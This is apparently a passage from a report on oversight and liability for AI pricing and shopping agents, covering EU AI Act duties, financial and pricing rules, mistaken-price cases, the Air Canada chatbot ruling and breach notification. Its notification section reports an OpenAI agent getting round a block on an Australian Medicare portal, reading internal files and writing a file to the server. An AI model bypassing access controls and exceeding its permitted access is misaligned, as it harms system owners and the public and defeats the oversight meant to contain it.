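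The retailer can combine the two approaches by making the director of pricing accountable for the whole arrangement while other people hold the separate powers. Before any incident, the director should be able to show what share of deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch, when staff last practised a shutdown, and who approved the current limits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way, but its main rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

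Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

Most retail pricing is outside these rules. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. That depends on whether they are part of certain regulated products or have a use on the Act's list. The list includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not pricing car insurance or retail goods such as kettles.

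Lawmakers singled out life and health insurance because a bad decision can seriously affect someone's life by excluding them from cover or discriminating against them. The same company can use agents for both high-risk and other purposes. If the retailer also used an agent to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use could be high-risk even though its pricing agent was not.

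The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, including insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They can also apply to British companies, because the Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's division of roles suits agents. One company may supply the underlying model, another may build the agent, and a third may deploy it, each knowing things the others don't. An insurer can appoint a competent overseer, as Article 26 requires, and still lack the information that person needs. The insurer therefore has to obtain that information through its contract with the supplier.

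Other EU law still applies to systems outside the high-risk category. Under consumer law, for example, a shop must tell consumers if it has personalised a price through automated decision-making, whatever kind of software it uses.

### Rules for finance and for prices

Financial regulators mostly extend existing duties to cover agents. FINRA, which supervises brokers in the United States, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or take so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. It suggests firms consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions and deciding where a person must step in.

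The report creates no new legal requirements. Brokers already have to supervise their business, including work done by software. EU trading rules are more specific and require a firm to be able to cancel its orders immediately.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines for financial institutions on AI risk in November 2025. The draft covers AI agents and makes the board and senior management responsible for overseeing the risk. It also expects firms to keep an inventory of where they use AI, which would help identify agents that have no owner.

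Pricing rules tend to target particular practices. Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses to display a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set the price. In 2026, Maryland passed a law against food shops using shoppers' personal data to charge them more. An agent that gives everybody the same price is much less likely to cause legal problems under such laws than one that also issues personal vouchers, so the retailer should record which customer data its agent can see.

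The bottled water example would be a legal problem in some places. In California, it is generally a crime to raise the price of essential goods by more than 10% after the authorities declare an emergency. An agent that doubled the price of water could therefore break the law even if its data and arithmetic were correct. This is another reason to require a manager's approval for price increases on protected products and to name the person who watches for emergency declarations.

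### Who pays for a wrong price

When an agent sells a £50 kettle for £4.99, the retailer's right to cancel depends partly on its terms. Many online shops state that the contract begins only when they dispatch the goods. Holding suspicious orders for an hour can therefore preserve the right to cancel as well as save stock.

A contract can be void if the buyer knew that the price was a mistake. In 2003 an employee of a Singapore online retailer accidentally listed a laser printer at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six friends ordered 1,606 of them. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall*, the courts held that the contracts were void because the buyers knew about the mistake. English law has a similar rule.

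When both sides trade by computer, it is harder to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update part of its software, so the exchange lost access to outside prices and its list of available orders shrank.

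B2C2's programmer had set its program to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each if the market had too few orders. That was 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine's software then forced other customers to buy at that price to close their positions. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court had to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. No one at B2C2 had been aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program, and at what he learned before the trades. He had chosen the 10-bitcoin price to protect B2C2, not to exploit buyers who were mistaken about the market. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One of the five judges would have allowed the reversal,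 reasoning that anyone who learned of such trades would have seen that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach in *Quoine* works for a program that does only what its programmer specified. It fits an AI agent less well, because the developer of a general shopping agent has probably never considered the particular products it buys. If such an agent ordered 100 kettles at £4.99, a court might look at the developer's knowledge, the customer's instructions or what the customer did after seeing the order, and *Quoine* doesn't settle which.

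Under these cases, the retailer's legal position is strongest when the price is absurd, but its hard limits should already block most absurd prices. A customer who buys a £50 kettle for £46, or 24 toilet rolls for the price of 12, can reasonably believe the offer is genuine. The retailer will therefore usually bear the losses from errors that look normal, which are also the ones its software is worst at finding.

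The retailer may be able to recover some of the money from the developer. Suppose a faulty update causes the 8% cut across all products and costs £160,000 in a day, but the contract caps the developer's liability at £60,000. The retailer still loses £100,000, and it recovers the £60,000 only if it can prove that the update caused the loss. It therefore has a direct financial interest in the access to incident records that Passi and Singh recommend.

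### Who pays for a wrong promise

An agent can also mislead a customer about a discount or a refund. In 2022 Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

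In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about fares. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

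The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but its reasoning suggests that a retailer can't avoid honoring a promise just by publishing the correct terms elsewhere. If the retailer's support agent confirms a wrong price, the retailer should expect to compensate a customer who relied on that price.

Customers may bear the loss when their own agent makes a mistake. Target, the American retailer, updated its terms in 2026 so that a purchase by a shopping agent counts as authorised by the customer who gave the agent access. If the agent orders twelve kettles instead of one, the customer has to pay for the extra ones or send them back. Such terms divide the loss between shop and customer, but they don't cover whether the customer can claim against the company that built the agent. Consumer law may also limit how far a shop can rely on them.

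### Telling the people affected

People harmed by an error can't claim a refund or protect themselves if they don't know about it. A case in Australia shows how long the news can take to reach them. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried a public website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site blocked the agent from some of the information, and the agent found a way around the block.

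It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
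| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it needed the time between discovery and notice for "validating and investigating the facts".

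The government was slow too. Its systems hadn't detected the breach, and the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists the failure to detect the breach among the matters under investigation. If OpenAI had been required to give notice within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the agency would have heard 26 days earlier. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that.

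According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament in October and described new internal safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

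In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid AI review. Prime Minister Albanese said these included mandatory reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text only recommends that officials consider reporting requirements and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose penalties.

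The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This test resembles the one for senior managers in Britain but applies to the developer. It could avoid a difficulty in *Quoine*, because a prosecutor could examine the company's precautions instead of looking for a person who intended what the software did.

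If the retailer's agent leaks customers' addresses, British and EU data protection law generally gives the retailer 72 hours from learning of the leak to notify the regulator. No such deadline applies to an ordinary wrong price, so the retailer should set its own. The head of customer service could send a first notice within a day of anyone confirming that customers had overpaid, even if engineers were still looking for the cause.

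The retailer should keep the name and phone number of someone who can act at suppliers and other companies, and call if an email gets no reply within a few hours. It also needs to watch its own inbox, because a team that reads messages once a day could leave a warning from a rival or a customer unread through four more rounds of price changes.
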